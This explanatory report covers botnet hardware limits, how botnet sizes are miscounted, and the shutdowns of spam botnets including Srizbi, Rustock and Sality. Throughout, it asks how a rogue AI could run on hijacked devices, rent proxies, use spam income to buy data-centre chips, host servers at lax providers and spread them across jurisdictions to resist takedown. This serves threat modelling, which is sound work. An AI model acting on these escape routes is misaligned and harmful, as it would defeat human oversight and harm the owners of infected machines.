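Restarting one of these boxes doesn't clean it. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage, so deleting the visible app achieves little. Synthient advises owners to throw the box away, according to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*. Owners who don't may keep an infected device for as long as it still plays films, but the operator can use the device only if it can find a working command server.

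### What the hardware can do

These botnets needed little memory or processing power from each device. Of the Mirai samples that Antonakakis and colleagues collected, 74 per cent were built for three types of 32-bit processor. Such processors can't normally use more than 4 gigabytes of memory, and cheap cameras and home routers have far less, typically 32 to 512 megabytes. A camera with 128 megabytes could hold less than 1 per cent of the 15-gigabyte compressed model described earlier, even if it ran nothing else. A video recorder may have a hard disk with room for the whole model, but reading the weights from the disk at 100 megabytes per second would take two and a half minutes per token.

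Television boxes are more capable than cameras and routers, usually with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory and a four-core ARM processor like those in inexpensive phones. Unit 42 found that Kimwolf included code written specifically for these chips, which prepared attack traffic faster by using instructions that process several numbers at once. Programs that run small language models on phones use the same kind of instruction.

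A box with 2 gigabytes of memory could run a very small model. A model with a billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up half a gigabyte, and the box could probably produce a few tokens per second. But a model that size is far less capable than one with 30 billion weights, and there is little reason to think it could plan an intrusion or keep a botnet running.

The larger model would have to be split across several boxes, as in the earlier example of twenty home computers. If each box could spare 1 gigabyte, 15 of them could hold it. Reading the weights at perhaps 5 gigabytes per second would take three seconds per token, and the hand-overs between boxes would add another 0.75 seconds. An answer of 500 tokens, about a page of text, would take half an hour if all 15 boxes stayed on.

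The devices do have internet connections and home IP addresses, and they can search for targets over long periods. Most of Mirai's bots scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, while machines infected by Slammer averaged about 6,000 times that rate. But 250 bytes per second allows about five connection attempts a second. At that rate, 250,000 bots could make as many attempts in under an hour as there are public addresses on IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the internet protocol. Relaying traffic also takes little memory or processing, and it attracts less attention than flooding a website. In October 2025 Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, partly to meet demand from companies collecting data for AI projects.

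A rogue AI could use a botnet like this to hide where it was running or to look for better machines, but it would still need the better machines to run on. It might be able to rent the botnet instead of building one. According to The Hacker News, Kimwolf's operators sold unlimited use of their proxies for about $1,400 a month.

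## Why counts of infected machines are unreliable

Published botnet sizes are a poor guide to how many devices respond at a given moment, which would matter to anyone who rented Kimwolf's devices or infected a similar number. Many are counts of internet addresses instead of machines, and some are totals of everything investigators have seen over several years.

### Footprint and live population

In 2007, estimates of how large botnets grew ranged from a few thousand machines to 350,000. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) blamed the confusion on the lack of a clear definition of size. They distinguished a botnet's footprint, the number of distinct machines it infected over a stated period, from its live population, the number of infected machines online and reachable at one moment.

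The live population determines how much work the operator can order right away. The footprint grows as long as the botnet infects new machines, even if it loses old ones just as fast. If a botnet always has 10,000 machines but replaces 1,000 of them with new ones every week, its footprint after a year is 62,000.

Even a count of live machines can mislead. Rajab and colleagues studied botnets that took orders in chat channels, where an observer could join and watch the other members. But an operator could log one bot in several times or move bots temporarily to another channel, and observers could not easily tell which channels belonged to the same botnet.

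### Ten days in control of Torpig

Most counts rely on IP addresses, which can make the total too high or too low. An infected machine may be counted again when its address changes, which would have inflated counts of Mirai. Computers behind the same home or office router share one public address, so several infected machines can be counted as one.

Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues measured both errors in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009) by taking over Torpig, a botnet that stole passwords and bank details from Windows computers. Its bots found their command server with a domain generation algorithm that produced one name a week, with a daily name as a fallback. They tried the .com version of the weekly name first, then .net, then .biz. The operators had not registered all the names in advance, so the researchers bought the .com and .net versions for three weeks starting on 25 January 2009.

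Torpig's bots accepted any server that replied in the right format, whereas Conficker's required a digital signature. The researchers' server acknowledged each report and sent no commands. If it had not replied, the bots would have tried the .biz address, which the criminals owned. An abuse complaint got the researchers' .com address suspended on 31 January, but the bots switched to their .net address. The researchers lost control on 4 February, when the operators used another program on the same machines to install a version of Torpig that looked for different domain names.

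Each Torpig bot sent an identifier computed from the model and serial number of its hard disk. The researchers saw 180,835 identifiers, but about 2,000 came with conflicting details, which suggested that some machines shared an identifier. When the researchers also used the system version, language settings and Torpig version to tell machines apart, the count rose to 182,914. Subtracting 114 apparent test systems and curious outsiders left 182,800 infected machines. Over the same ten days, the server received connections from 1,247,642 addresses.

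Infected machines used an average of 6.8 addresses each over ten days. Since each started with one, it gained about 5.8 more, or roughly 0.6 a day. Some changed addresses far more often, with 706 machines using more than 100 each and one using 694. How often providers changed addresses also varied by country. Germany had 13.4 addresses per infected machine and the United States had 2.9, so counting addresses made Germany appear to have twice as many infections as the United States when it had fewer than half as many.

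The figure of 0.6 address changes a day per machine is probably too low, because about 49,000 of the machines caught Torpig during the ten days and had less time to change address, and because the calculation ignores shared addresses. Stone-Gross and colleagues found one group of 9,336 bots behind only 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses there would have missed 70 per cent of the machines.

Shared IP addresses also affected Microsoft's count of infected machines in June 2013, after it disrupted a family of botnets called Citadel. Its sinkhole received connections from nearly 1.3 million addresses in a week. The total rose to more than 1.9 million when Microsoft used the descriptions sent by the machines' browser software to tell apart machines at the same address. But that figure could still count a computer twice if its address changed during the week.

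The gap between the number of addresses and the number of machines grows with the length of the count. In the Torpig botnet, hourly counts of the two differed by only 1.3 per cent, because bots reported every 20 minutes and few changed address within the hour. Over a day, the difference was 36.5 per cent. More than three-quarters of the machines appeared in the first 48 hours, but new addresses kept appearing throughout, at an average of 4,690 an hour. If the researchers had kept control of the botnet for a month, the number of addresses would have risen far more than the number of machines.

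The live population averaged 48,532, about a quarter of the footprint and 4 per cent of the address count. It peaked at over 70,000 at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both Europe and the United States had their computers on, and was lowest twelve hours later.

### Storm and its other visitors

Stone-Gross and colleagues could count Torpig's bots accurately because all of them reported to one server. To count the bots in a peer-to-peer botnet, researchers often use a crawler, a program that gets from each bot a list of other bots, contacts those, and continues until it finds no new ones. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, describes a crawler they built for Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam. In a typical day the crawler found more than 900,000 identifiers and more than 300,000 addresses, but they thought the real number of bots was probably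 below 40,000.

Identifiers were almost useless for counting Storm bots, although they had worked well for Torpig. Each Storm bot picked an identifier at random when it started, but a flaw in the random-number generator limited the choice to 32,767 values. At least 96 per cent of the 900,000 identifiers therefore couldn't have come from Storm bots, and some of the real bots shared identifiers.

Many of the false identifiers came from people studying the botnet or trying to disrupt it. Kanich and colleagues list seven other parties active on the network on 4 April 2008, in Germany, Iran, Sweden, France and the United States. The German party was flooding the network with thousands of fake addresses. The researchers' own crawler also added false identifiers, because it chose a new one for every message. Over time, anyone else counting identifiers would have mistaken the crawler for millions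 of bots.

Until October 2007, the Storm botnet shared its network with ordinary file-sharing programs. One method of telling the two apart, based on the kind of data each machine published, classed 94 per cent of the machines in a day's sample as Storm bots, when the true share was 35 per cent.

Crawlers miss machines too, since a home router may block their messages. In January 2008, Kanich and colleagues changed their crawler for the Storm botnet so that it replied to bots that contacted it and was easier for them to find. The number of bots it classed as active rose from 22,833 the day before the change to 37,472 the day after. Storm is unlikely to have grown by nearly two-thirds in two days, so most of the increase probably came from better measurement.

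### Why large numbers get quoted

A security company can sell more protection against a botnet of ten million machines than against one of 50,000, and an agency can use the larger number to ask for money. *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* (Rashid, 2011) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concluded in 2011 that published sizes were inaccurate because people had so much incentive to exaggerate. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2007) had already joked that funding for botnet research was by then just based on counting bots.

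Counts sometimes change units as they grow, such as from internet addresses to computers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biggest-ever criminal botnet links computers in more than 172 countries* reports that the security firm Unveillance was tracking about 2 million addresses one autumn and more than 25 million "enslaved computers" seven months later. Its founder thought at least 6 per cent of the internet's 4 billion addresses were infected machines, which would be about 240 million.

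Experts' counts can also differ widely without anyone exaggerating. In 2012, several companies tried to count the Macs infected with Flashback malware. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* says one firm reported that infections had dropped to tens of thousands, while another still saw 700,000. Researchers also disagreed about the size of Eleven11bot, a botnet of cameras and video recorders discovered in early 2025. Nokia's researchers first estimated about 30,000 devices, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, counted about 86,000. Within weeks, researchers had cut the estimate to fewer than 5,000.

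Gunter Ollmann, then at the security company Damballa, criticised antivirus companies for often extrapolating a botnet's size from the number of computers its malware had infected. That number does not show how many of those computers the operator can use.

### Three sizes for Sality

On 31 August 2026, US and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike cut off Sality, a botnet that dates from 2003, by feeding its bots false addresses. Reports of the operation variously put the botnet's size at 11 million, one million and 15,000.

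According to The Brussels Times (2026), investigators have so far linked 11 million IP addresses to Sality. That total covers many years and is a poor guide to the number of infected machines. At Torpig's rate of address changes, a botnet of just 15,000 machines would use 11 million addresses in under four years if no address repeated. Addresses do repeat, so it would take longer, but Sality had more than twenty years and, for part of that time, far more machines.

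The figure of one million comes from Europol, the EU's police agency, and describes the botnet at its peak. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports Europol as saying that the operator had access to "up to" that many machines, which makes the figure an upper limit. Infosecurity Magazine changed this to "over one million", which makes it a minimum. The Brussels Times doesn't say when the peak was or how the machines were counted, so the million could be the number infected at one time or the total found over months.

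CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives the smallest number, more than 15,000 machines to which the operator could send malware. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* says these machines were still connected when the botnet was disrupted. Of the three numbers, this is the closest to a count of machines connected at one moment, but the count took time because most of them were behind firewalls or routers and CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* presents the number as if it were the total the botnet had infected in 23 years.

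The operator therefore had roughly 15,000 machines to work with that summer. That was less than 2 per cent of the reported peak, and about one machine for every 730 addresses in the largest figure.

### From a headline to usable machines

A reader can convert a headline number into machines usable at one moment by finding out what the investigators counted and over what period, then multiplying the number by the share that was live in a comparable count. The Torpig botnet provides the best set of shares because Stone-Gross and colleagues counted it in several ways.

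| What the headline counts | Torpig's figure | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses in one hour | about 49,000 | 0.99 |
| Addresses in one day | about 180,000 | 0.27 |
| Machines over ten days | 182,800 | 0.27 |
| Addresses over ten days | 1,247,642 | 0.04 |

The second and third rows match by coincidence. A one-day tally of addresses counts some machines more than once, and in Torpig's case these repeats brought the total close to the ten-day footprint.

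CERT Polska's *Virut botnet report* (2013) records an average of 270,000 addresses a day connecting to its sinkhole for the Virut botnet. Judging by the Torpig botnet, this means about 73,000 machines were probably online at a typical moment. The estimate is rough because almost half the infected machines were in Egypt, Pakistan and India, where providers may reassign addresses more or less often than those of Torpig's victims did.

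The shares also need adjusting for the type of device. Torpig infected personal computers, which people switch off, while cameras and television boxes usually stay on, so more of an IoT botnet's footprint should be online at any one time. The two types of device seem to change addresses at broadly similar rates, though. Synthient's figures for Kimwolf, about 12 million addresses a week and 2 million devices, give 6 addresses per device, compared with Torpig's 6.8 over ten days.

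An operator whose work must run around the clock should plan on the day's lowest hourly count, not the average. No multiplier can convert a total of addresses collected over many years into a number of machines, because addresses keep accumulating after the machines behind them are gone. For a botnet tracked for that long, only a recent hourly or daily count is of much use.

How infected machines were counted matters more than the headline figure. In June 2026, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) announced that a botnet it had taken offline with the police consisted of at least 17 million infected devices. If that figure counts distinct machines over about ten days, the table implies that about 4.5 million were online at once. If it counts addresses over ten days, the number online falls to about 660,000, and if it is a lifetime total of addresses, like Sality's, the number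 could be as low as 23,000.

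## Spam botnets and the shutdown of their hosting

In the years after 2004, most of the largest botnets existed to send spam. Their operators kept tens or hundreds of thousands of unreliable home computers working steadily on one task, much as a rogue AI on hijacked machines would have to. The orders came from servers at a small number of hosting companies, so defenders could disrupt the botnets by cutting off those servers, as they did in November 2008 and March 2011. Srizbi came back within weeks of the 2008 shutdown, but Rustock never returned after the one in 2011.

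### How a spam botnet worked

Early spam botnets only relayed mail. The spammer's own servers composed each message and passed it through a hijacked computer, which hid the message's origin. SecureWorks, a security company, traces this method to a worm called Sobig in about 2003. Spammers had to pay for enough servers and bandwidth to send every message themselves, and home routers blocked outside connections to many of the hijacked computers.

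In about 2004, botnet operators began sending each hijacked machine a template and a list of email addresses, and the machine composed and delivered the spam itself. Home connections were useful because many mail providers refuse messages from internet addresses that have already sent spam, and a large botnet had many addresses with no such history.

Srizbi was the part of a commercial product called Reactor Mailer that sent the mail. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) describes how a customer set up a campaign on the product's control panel and the server divided it into batches. An infected machine requested a batch, sent the mail and reported back, and the server added up the reports for the customer. The malware stopped sending whenever somebody touched the mouse or keyboard, presumably so the owner wouldn't notice a slow connection.

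Storm, the peer-to-peer botnet that researchers had trouble counting, worked in a similar way. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) found that each newly infected machine tested whether other computers could reach it. If they could, it became a proxy and relayed messages. Otherwise it became a worker and sent spam, if its internet connection let it contact outside mail servers. Workers collected batches of work through the proxies and reported each successful delivery and the reason for each failure. The batches came from a handful of master servers, usually at hosting companies that ignored complaints. Storm's machines could find one another without a central directory, but they still depended on these servers for work.

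This arrangement worked well even though the machines were unreliable. Workers stayed connected to the researchers' proxies for 40 minutes on average, and over 40 per cent left within a minute. When a worker disappeared, the operator lost part of one batch. Workers whose proxy failed switched to another.

SecureWorks estimated the size of the main botnets in April 2008 from one day's spam sent to its customers. If the same internet addresses kept sending spam to several customers, the botnet was probably small. The last column shows SecureWorks's figure for each botnet's daily capacity divided by the number of machines.

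| Botnet | Machines | Spam per day | Spam per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | 315,000 | 60 billion | 190,000 |
| Rustock | 150,000 | 30 billion | 200,000 |
| Cutwail | 125,000 | 16 billion | 128,000 |
| Storm | 85,000 (35,000 sending) | 3 billion | 86,000 per sending machine |

Stewart (2009), who led malware research at SecureWorks, put Cutwail at 175,000 machines in January 2009. At about the same time, the security firm MessageLabs reported more than a million IP addresses, according to Softpedia's *Spam Distribution Reaches Almost pre McColo Levels*. That is about six addresses per machine, close to the 6.8 per machine for the Torpig botnet over ten days, so the two firms may well have been describing the same botnet.

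Rustock's size is harder to estimate. Stewart estimated 130,000 machines in January 2009, while MessageLabs estimated 1.3 to 2 million for that August and September, as Help Net Security's *Top 10 botnets and their impact* reports. Rustock often sent spam at full capacity for a short time and then went quiet for days, so a count based on one day's spam could miss many of its machines.

### What a spamming machine earned

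In March and April 2008, Kanich and colleagues measured what Storm's spam brought in. They infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and altered the orders that passed through them. Worker bots then sent the spam they would have sent anyway, but with links to websites the researchers had built. One site copied an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. Each link to it carried a code identifying the message it came from, and the researchers discarded visits that looked automated. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the site showed an error message and the researchers counted the click as a sale.

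Over 26 days, the workers were assigned 347,590,389 pharmacy messages to send. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The site had 10,522 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages assigned. The sales totaled $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had handled about 1.5 per cent of Storm's workers, which puts sales for the whole campaign at around $7,000 a day. This is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had claimed Storm's spam generated. The estimate is based on only 28 sales, so chance alone makes it uncertain by a third or more in either direction. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the buyers would have completed payment, or how many would have ordered again.

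SecureWorks' estimate of 35,000 sending machines dates from the same weeks, so each machine generated about 20 cents of sales a day. Spammers who advertised for online pharmacies typically received 40 to 50 per cent of the sale price. At that rate, the operators earned at most about 10 cents per sending machine per day from this campaign, or $3 a month. Their total income was higher because they also ran other campaigns, but nobody measured those.

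Spam services at the time charged a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, the pharmacy campaign would have cost more than $25,000, around ten times its sales. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves. The pharmacy campaign and the spam that spread Storm both used email addresses collected from infected computers, unlike the botnet's smaller campaigns.

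Spam was much better at recruiting machines than at selling pills. The researchers also replaced links to Storm's malware, which posed as software for viewing an electronic postcard, with links to a harmless program. About one in 229,000 messages led somebody to run it (541 out of about 124 million). If the researchers saw 1.5 per cent of the workers, these two short campaigns would have added about 36,000 machines to Storm, two-fifths of its estimated size. Antivirus software might have blocked the real malware on some of them, but replacing lost machines was clearly cheap, which helps to explain how a botnet could survive on a few cents per machine.

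A rogue AI could also spend a botnet's earnings on better hardware. Half of $7,000 a day would rent about 70 data-centre AI chips around the clock, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Those chips would probably be more useful for running a large model than the 35,000 home computers that earned the money, although the AI would need a company willing to rent them to it.

Storm shut down in September 2008. Stewart attributes its decline to researchers who exploited mistakes in its encryption, and to Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which cleaned hundreds of thousands of infected computers at a time. Peer-to-peer control had kept anyone from taking over the whole botnet at once, but it didn't stop Microsoft from removing the malware from individual machines.

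### McColo

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. Its customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child abuse images and the operators of several botnets, and complaints to the company achieved little. Reactor Mailer seems to have been its largest customer, with at least 25 servers there. Srizbi's command servers were all in the same McColo building, which Stern calls a critical error.

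In November 2008, the Washington Post showed Brian Krebs's findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two private companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both stopped serving McColo on 11 November, without a seizure or an arrest. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) counts six major botnets that lost contact with their command servers as a result.

Spam worldwide fell immediately, by 50 to 75 per cent depending on who measured it. Clayton confirmed a large drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, but found that it varied with the kind of spam. For some of those customers, the provider rejected mail sent to addresses that didn't exist. These rejections fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. A network that received a lot of such mail would have seen a much bigger improvement than other networks.

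The computers that had sent the spam were still infected. A week after the shutdown, the security company FireEye (2008) had seen connection attempts from more than 450,000 IP addresses to Srizbi's disconnected servers. Srizbi had a domain generation algorithm in case its computers lost contact with those servers. Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented* reports that the algorithm produced four domain names a day. FireEye worked out the algorithm and began registering the names before the operators could.

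According to the press report *Massive botnet returns from the dead*, FireEye registered a couple of hundred names, then stopped because it could not afford to keep buying them. It did not have the help from domain registries that the Conficker Working Group had a few months later. At four names a day, 200 would have lasted seven weeks, so different versions of Srizbi probably used different lists. The operators soon registered some of the names that FireEye had left and pointed them at servers in Estonia. By 27 November, at least 50,000 infected machines had contacted the new servers, according to domain-b's *Spam volume expected to increase with Botnet coming back to life* (2008). The Estonian host lost its connection within days, but the algorithm kept producing new names.

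Experts disagree about how far Srizbi recovered. Stewart wrote on 13 January 2009 that it had not recovered and might be finished. Stern, who worked for the email security company IronPort, found that by early February it was again sending 60 per cent of all spam, its peak share, and that total spam had returned to its level before the shutdown. Both could be right if most of the recovery came in late January. Stern's evidence is more direct, because IronPort could identify Srizbi's connections by their distinctive technical signature.

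Other botnets had meanwhile taken over some of the business. Spammers often rented their botnets, and Stewart thought that many of them moved to one that still worked. Cutwail hardly depended on McColo, and its output rose after the shutdown. Even botnets that had lost their servers could recover. Most of Rustock's machines had fixed McColo addresses in their malware and no easy way to find new servers, yet by January the botnet was only 13 per cent smaller than in SecureWorks' count of the previous April.

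Microsoft ended Srizbi by cleaning the infected machines. It added the botnet to its removal tool on 10 February 2009, and the tool cleaned nearly all of the machines within weeks. Stern saw no attempt by the operators to recover the rest, and IronPort's measurements of total spam fell back to mid-2007 levels. However, Martin (2009) reported in *Spam levels recover* in April that spam had returned to its level before the McColo shutdown. The two measurements may differ because they come from networks that received different kinds of spam.

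Cutwail suffered a similar but smaller disruption in June 2009, when another hosting company, 3FN, went offline. The botnet lost command servers, and spam from one of its two versions collapsed. By 9 June, that version had new servers at other companies and was back to about a quarter of its earlier volume, according to the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus (2009).

### Rustock

By early 2011, Rustock was the world's most active spam botnet. Its bursts of spam regularly made up 80 per cent of the world total, and Microsoft estimated that it had about a million infected computers. All but two of its more than 100 command servers were in the United States, many at small hosting companies (Krebs on Security, 2011).

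Krebs used FireEye's records to calculate that these servers had lasted an average of 251 days, and many would have lasted longer if nobody had seized them. Wholesale Internet, a company in Kansas City, had 16 of them in its network. Its chief technology officer said he had never heard of Rustock until US marshals arrived, but Spamhaus and the Shadowserver Foundation replied that they had sent the company several reports over the previous six months. Large botnets could therefore run for months on ordinary rented servers, at companies that may not have known what they were hosting. A rogue AI with some money might be able to do the same, at least for the servers it needed to coordinate its machines.

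Microsoft sued Rustock's unknown operators in a federal court in Washington State. A year earlier, it had used a civil suit against the Waledac botnet to take over 276 domain names, but Rustock's machines mainly contacted fixed numerical addresses, so Microsoft needed the servers as well. Its lawyers relied on a provision of US trademark law, normally used against fake handbags and pirated DVDs, that lets a court order the seizure of counterfeit goods without warning the seller. Microsoft argued that the servers held spam templates that misused its trademarks and those of Pfizer, the maker of Viagra. Mark Rasch, a former computer crimes prosecutor, objected that a hard drive can contain a great deal of unrelated data, and said he would prefer a separate legal procedure with privacy protections.

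Microsoft and its partners spent about six months preparing to shut down Rustock. On 16 March 2011, they and the marshals went to five hosting companies in seven US cities, from Seattle to Scranton, and seized drives and servers. The companies' internet providers cut off the addresses Rustock used, and Dutch police helped dismantle command servers outside the United States (Microsoft, *Taking Down Botnets*, 2011). The court also gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 domain names that the infected machines could use to find new servers. Microsoft bought other names Rustock might try later, asked domain registries to help with the cost, and worked with China's computer emergency team to block registrations there.

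Rustock had just started one of its bursts of spam that afternoon when its output dropped to almost nothing. Dark Reading's *Botnet Postmortem* reports that by July the number of infected computers was less than half the March figure.

### Why Srizbi came back and Rustock did not

The biggest difference was what happened to the fallback domains. In 2008, one security company was paying for them and soon had to stop. In 2011, a court order covered more than 1,500, and a much richer company was prepared to buy others. Rustock's history supports this explanation. It lost most of its command servers in both shutdowns but recovered from the 2008 one, after which nobody made a lasting effort to keep its operators out. The botnet may have changed between the shutdowns, but its machines relied on fixed addresses both times.

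Surprise probably helped too. Microsoft kept its plans secret and shut down all the servers at once, so the operators had no chance to send their machines a new address. The marshals also took the hardware, whereas after the McColo shutdown Reactor Mailer's owners were rumoured to have recovered their servers from the building, though Stern could not confirm this.

About a million computers were still infected the day Rustock went silent, so removing the malware cannot explain the silence. Removing it did reduce the number of computers the operators could hope to regain, and it seems to be what finally ended Srizbi.

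Rustock's operators may also have decided to give up. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* notes that the command servers of another botnet, Harnig, stopped responding shortly after Rustock's, although Harnig's owners still controlled them. FireEye suspected a connection between the two botnets. If the same people ran both, they may have abandoned working servers to avoid being identified. A rogue AI would not fear arrest, so the risk of being identified might not deter it.

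Spreading its servers across more companies protected Rustock from a shutdown by any one host, which had been Srizbi's weakness, but this helped little because one country's courts could reach nearly all of the servers. If the servers had been divided among a dozen countries, shutting them down on the same day would have required the cooperation of a dozen legal systems.

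## How botnets are taken down, and how often they return

Defenders can cut a botnet off from its operator by seizing its servers, taking over its domain names, feeding its machines false addresses or having the operator arrested. Almost all of these methods leave the malware in place, and some of the best-known botnets were running again within a year, though often on newly infected machines.

### What each method removes and leaves

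Shirazi (2015) defines a botnet takedown as the actions that identify and disrupt the botnet's command infrastructure. This doesn't include cleaning the infected machines, which takedown operations rarely do.

Seizing a botnet's servers removes the computers that give the orders, along with any stolen data on them. The infected machines keep running the malware and try whatever backup addresses it contains. Sometimes their owners also need the criminals' servers to reach websites. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes how DNSChanger altered the settings of more than 300,000 computers so that they looked up website addresses on servers run by the criminals, who swapped in their own adverts. When the authorities seized those servers in late 2011, a nonprofit ran clean replacements until July 2012 so that the victims would not lose access to most websites.

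Taking over domain names works when the malware finds its servers by name. The operator keeps any names the defenders miss and may try to get the others back. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a domain registrar to return their names. If the malware computes new names every day, defenders have to register or block them in advance for as long as infected machines remain, as the Conficker Working Group did.

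Defenders usually redirect seized domain names to a sinkhole, a server they control. This gives them a list of infected addresses to pass on to internet providers, but it leaves the malware on the machines. In 2016, police sinkholed more than 800,000 domains used by Avalanche, a network that served many kinds of malware, and arrested five suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybercrime network Avalanche brought down by global operation*. A year later, Europol reported that 55 per cent of the computers originally infected were still infected, so police and their partners kept the sinkholes running for another year. If they had let the domain names lapse, another criminal could have registered them and tried to take over the machines.

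Defenders can poison the peer lists in a peer-to-peer botnet by replacing the addresses of other bots with those of sinkholes. The malware stays on each machine, and if it has a backup channel, the operator may be able to use it to restore the lists.

An arrest removes the person who would otherwise rebuild the botnet, but it leaves the machines infected, and accomplices may still have the code. Investigators also have to identify the operator and find a country willing to make the arrest.

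Operators who expect a takedown give their malware several command channels, so that defenders have to cut all of them at once. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, one stored the command server's address on the Solana blockchain, much as Kimwolf used Ethereum, and another used the BitTorrent file-sharing network. CrowdStrike and Google cut off its channels simultaneously in May 2026, although the blockchain record had led some people to think the botnet unkillable, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*. A permanent record of a server's address is of little use once the server is gone, but an operator who is still free can add a record for a new one.

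### Domain names that takedowns miss

A botnet's operator may keep control if a takedown misses even one of its domain names. Nadji and colleagues built a program to find the names that earlier takedowns had overlooked. It started with the names in the court order and searched records of past lookups for others that had pointed to the same servers during the preceding week. Then it marked the names that known malware had contacted, and those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious. It also ran samples of the malware while making its usual servers appear dead, to see where it would try to connect instead.

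To judge a takedown, the researchers compared how often customers of a large North American internet provider looked up two sets of names:

takedown improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the names the program found / median daily lookups of the names the defenders took

A ratio of 1 or less suggests that the defenders took down the important domain names, while a ratio far above 1 suggests that they missed busy ones.

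For domain names that known malware had contacted, the ratio was 0.91 in the Kelihos takedown of September 2011 and 0.98 in Microsoft's action against Zeus botnets in March 2012. It was 13.8 in September 2012, when Microsoft took control of 3322.org, a domain service used by the Nitol botnet. Microsoft redirected only names that ended in 3322.org, but malware using the same servers also looked up many names registered elsewhere. The ratios for names that merely scored badly were higher, at 5.7, 3.9 and 19 respectively, but some of those names may have been unrelated to the botnets.

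The Zeus case also shows how defenders can get in each other's way. Another organisation was already sinkholing some of the Zeus domains, and the number of lookups reaching its sinkhole fell after Microsoft's action. Nadji and colleagues suspect the two were competing for the same domains.

Kelihos survived even a thorough seizure of its domains. Samples of its malware from before the takedown already contained a peer-to-peer backup. Such backups were uncommon, and researchers who examined 45 active botnets concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by targeting domain names alone. The botnets that became famous for surviving takedowns were therefore harder to disable than most.

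### Attacking the peer lists

*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) models peer-to-peer botnets, which are harder to take down, as directed graphs. Each infected machine is a node, and an edge runs from one machine to another if the first has the second in its peer list. Some machines are routable, meaning that others can contact them directly. The rest are offline or behind home routers.

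Defenders can attack the links between a botnet's machines in two ways. Partitioning removes every link between one group of machines and another, so that orders given to one group never reach the other. Sinkholing goes further, and succeeds when every live machine's peer list contains at least one sinkhole, which is a machine the defenders control, and no other routable machine. A bot that receives an order can then pass it only to the defenders.

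Both attacks are possible because bots have to cooperate with machines they can't identify. Checking identities securely would require a central authority, which peer-to-peer designs are meant to avoid. The operator could issue every bot a certificate, but defenders could get one by infecting a computer of their own.

The botnets had defences against takedown. Zeus's peer-to-peer version automatically blocked machines that contacted it too often, as a sinkhole would if its operators rushed. Sality kept a reputation score for each peer, so a newcomer could not immediately displace an established one. Several botnets used backup channels to recover from attacks on their peer lists.

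Sality was also unusually difficult to map, because each bot answered a request for peers with only one address, chosen at random. On one day in November 2012, a crawler found 22,351 addresses in the larger of Sality's two networks. The researchers had also planted a sensor, a fake bot that waits for others to contact it, and left it for three weeks so that its address could spread among the bots. On the same day, 912,090 addresses contacted the sensor, about 41 times as many as the crawler found.

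A weakly designed botnet can last as long as a well-designed one if nobody tries to take it down. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer families, although Rossow and colleagues thought it fairly easy to sinkhole.

### Sality

Sality's design survived longer than any of the others. Its first version appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and a peer-to-peer version followed in 2008. Infections spread whenever somebody copied an infected file to a shared folder or USB stick, even if the operator did nothing. The operator used the machines to send spam, relay traffic and steal passwords. *Sality* (2011), a report by the security company Symantec, also mentions distributed computing tasks such as password cracking, which divides easily among many machines.

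The takedown of Sality on 31 August 2026 exploited the way its bots kept their peer lists up to date. Each bot held a limited list of "super peers", infected machines that others could contact directly, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Peers that answered gained reputation, and those that didn't lost it and eventually dropped off the list. Any publicly reachable machine that responded correctly could join the network, so CrowdStrike could add its own machines.

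CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that bots discarded the genuine super peers, then inserted sinkholes in the emptied lists. It started with the super peers themselves because they relayed orders to all the other bots.

CrowdStrike could clear the list on a machine behind a firewall or home router only when that machine contacted a sinkhole during its own checks. A computer that is on for eight hours a day makes about a dozen rounds of checks daily, so most machines in regular use should have made contact fairly soon. A machine that was in storage on 31 August would not do so until somebody switched it on.

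Sality bots could also hold lists of web addresses from which to download more malware, so a machine cut off from the network could still have installed something new. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania therefore acted against domains linked to Sality at the same time, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes.

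The operator can no longer send the machines anything, but programs already on them still run. For eight years the main one was EggJagger. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, EggJagger replaces it with one of the operator's. It doesn't need new instructions to do that, so it may still be diverting payments. The Shadowserver Foundation is helping internet providers find and warn the machines' owners.

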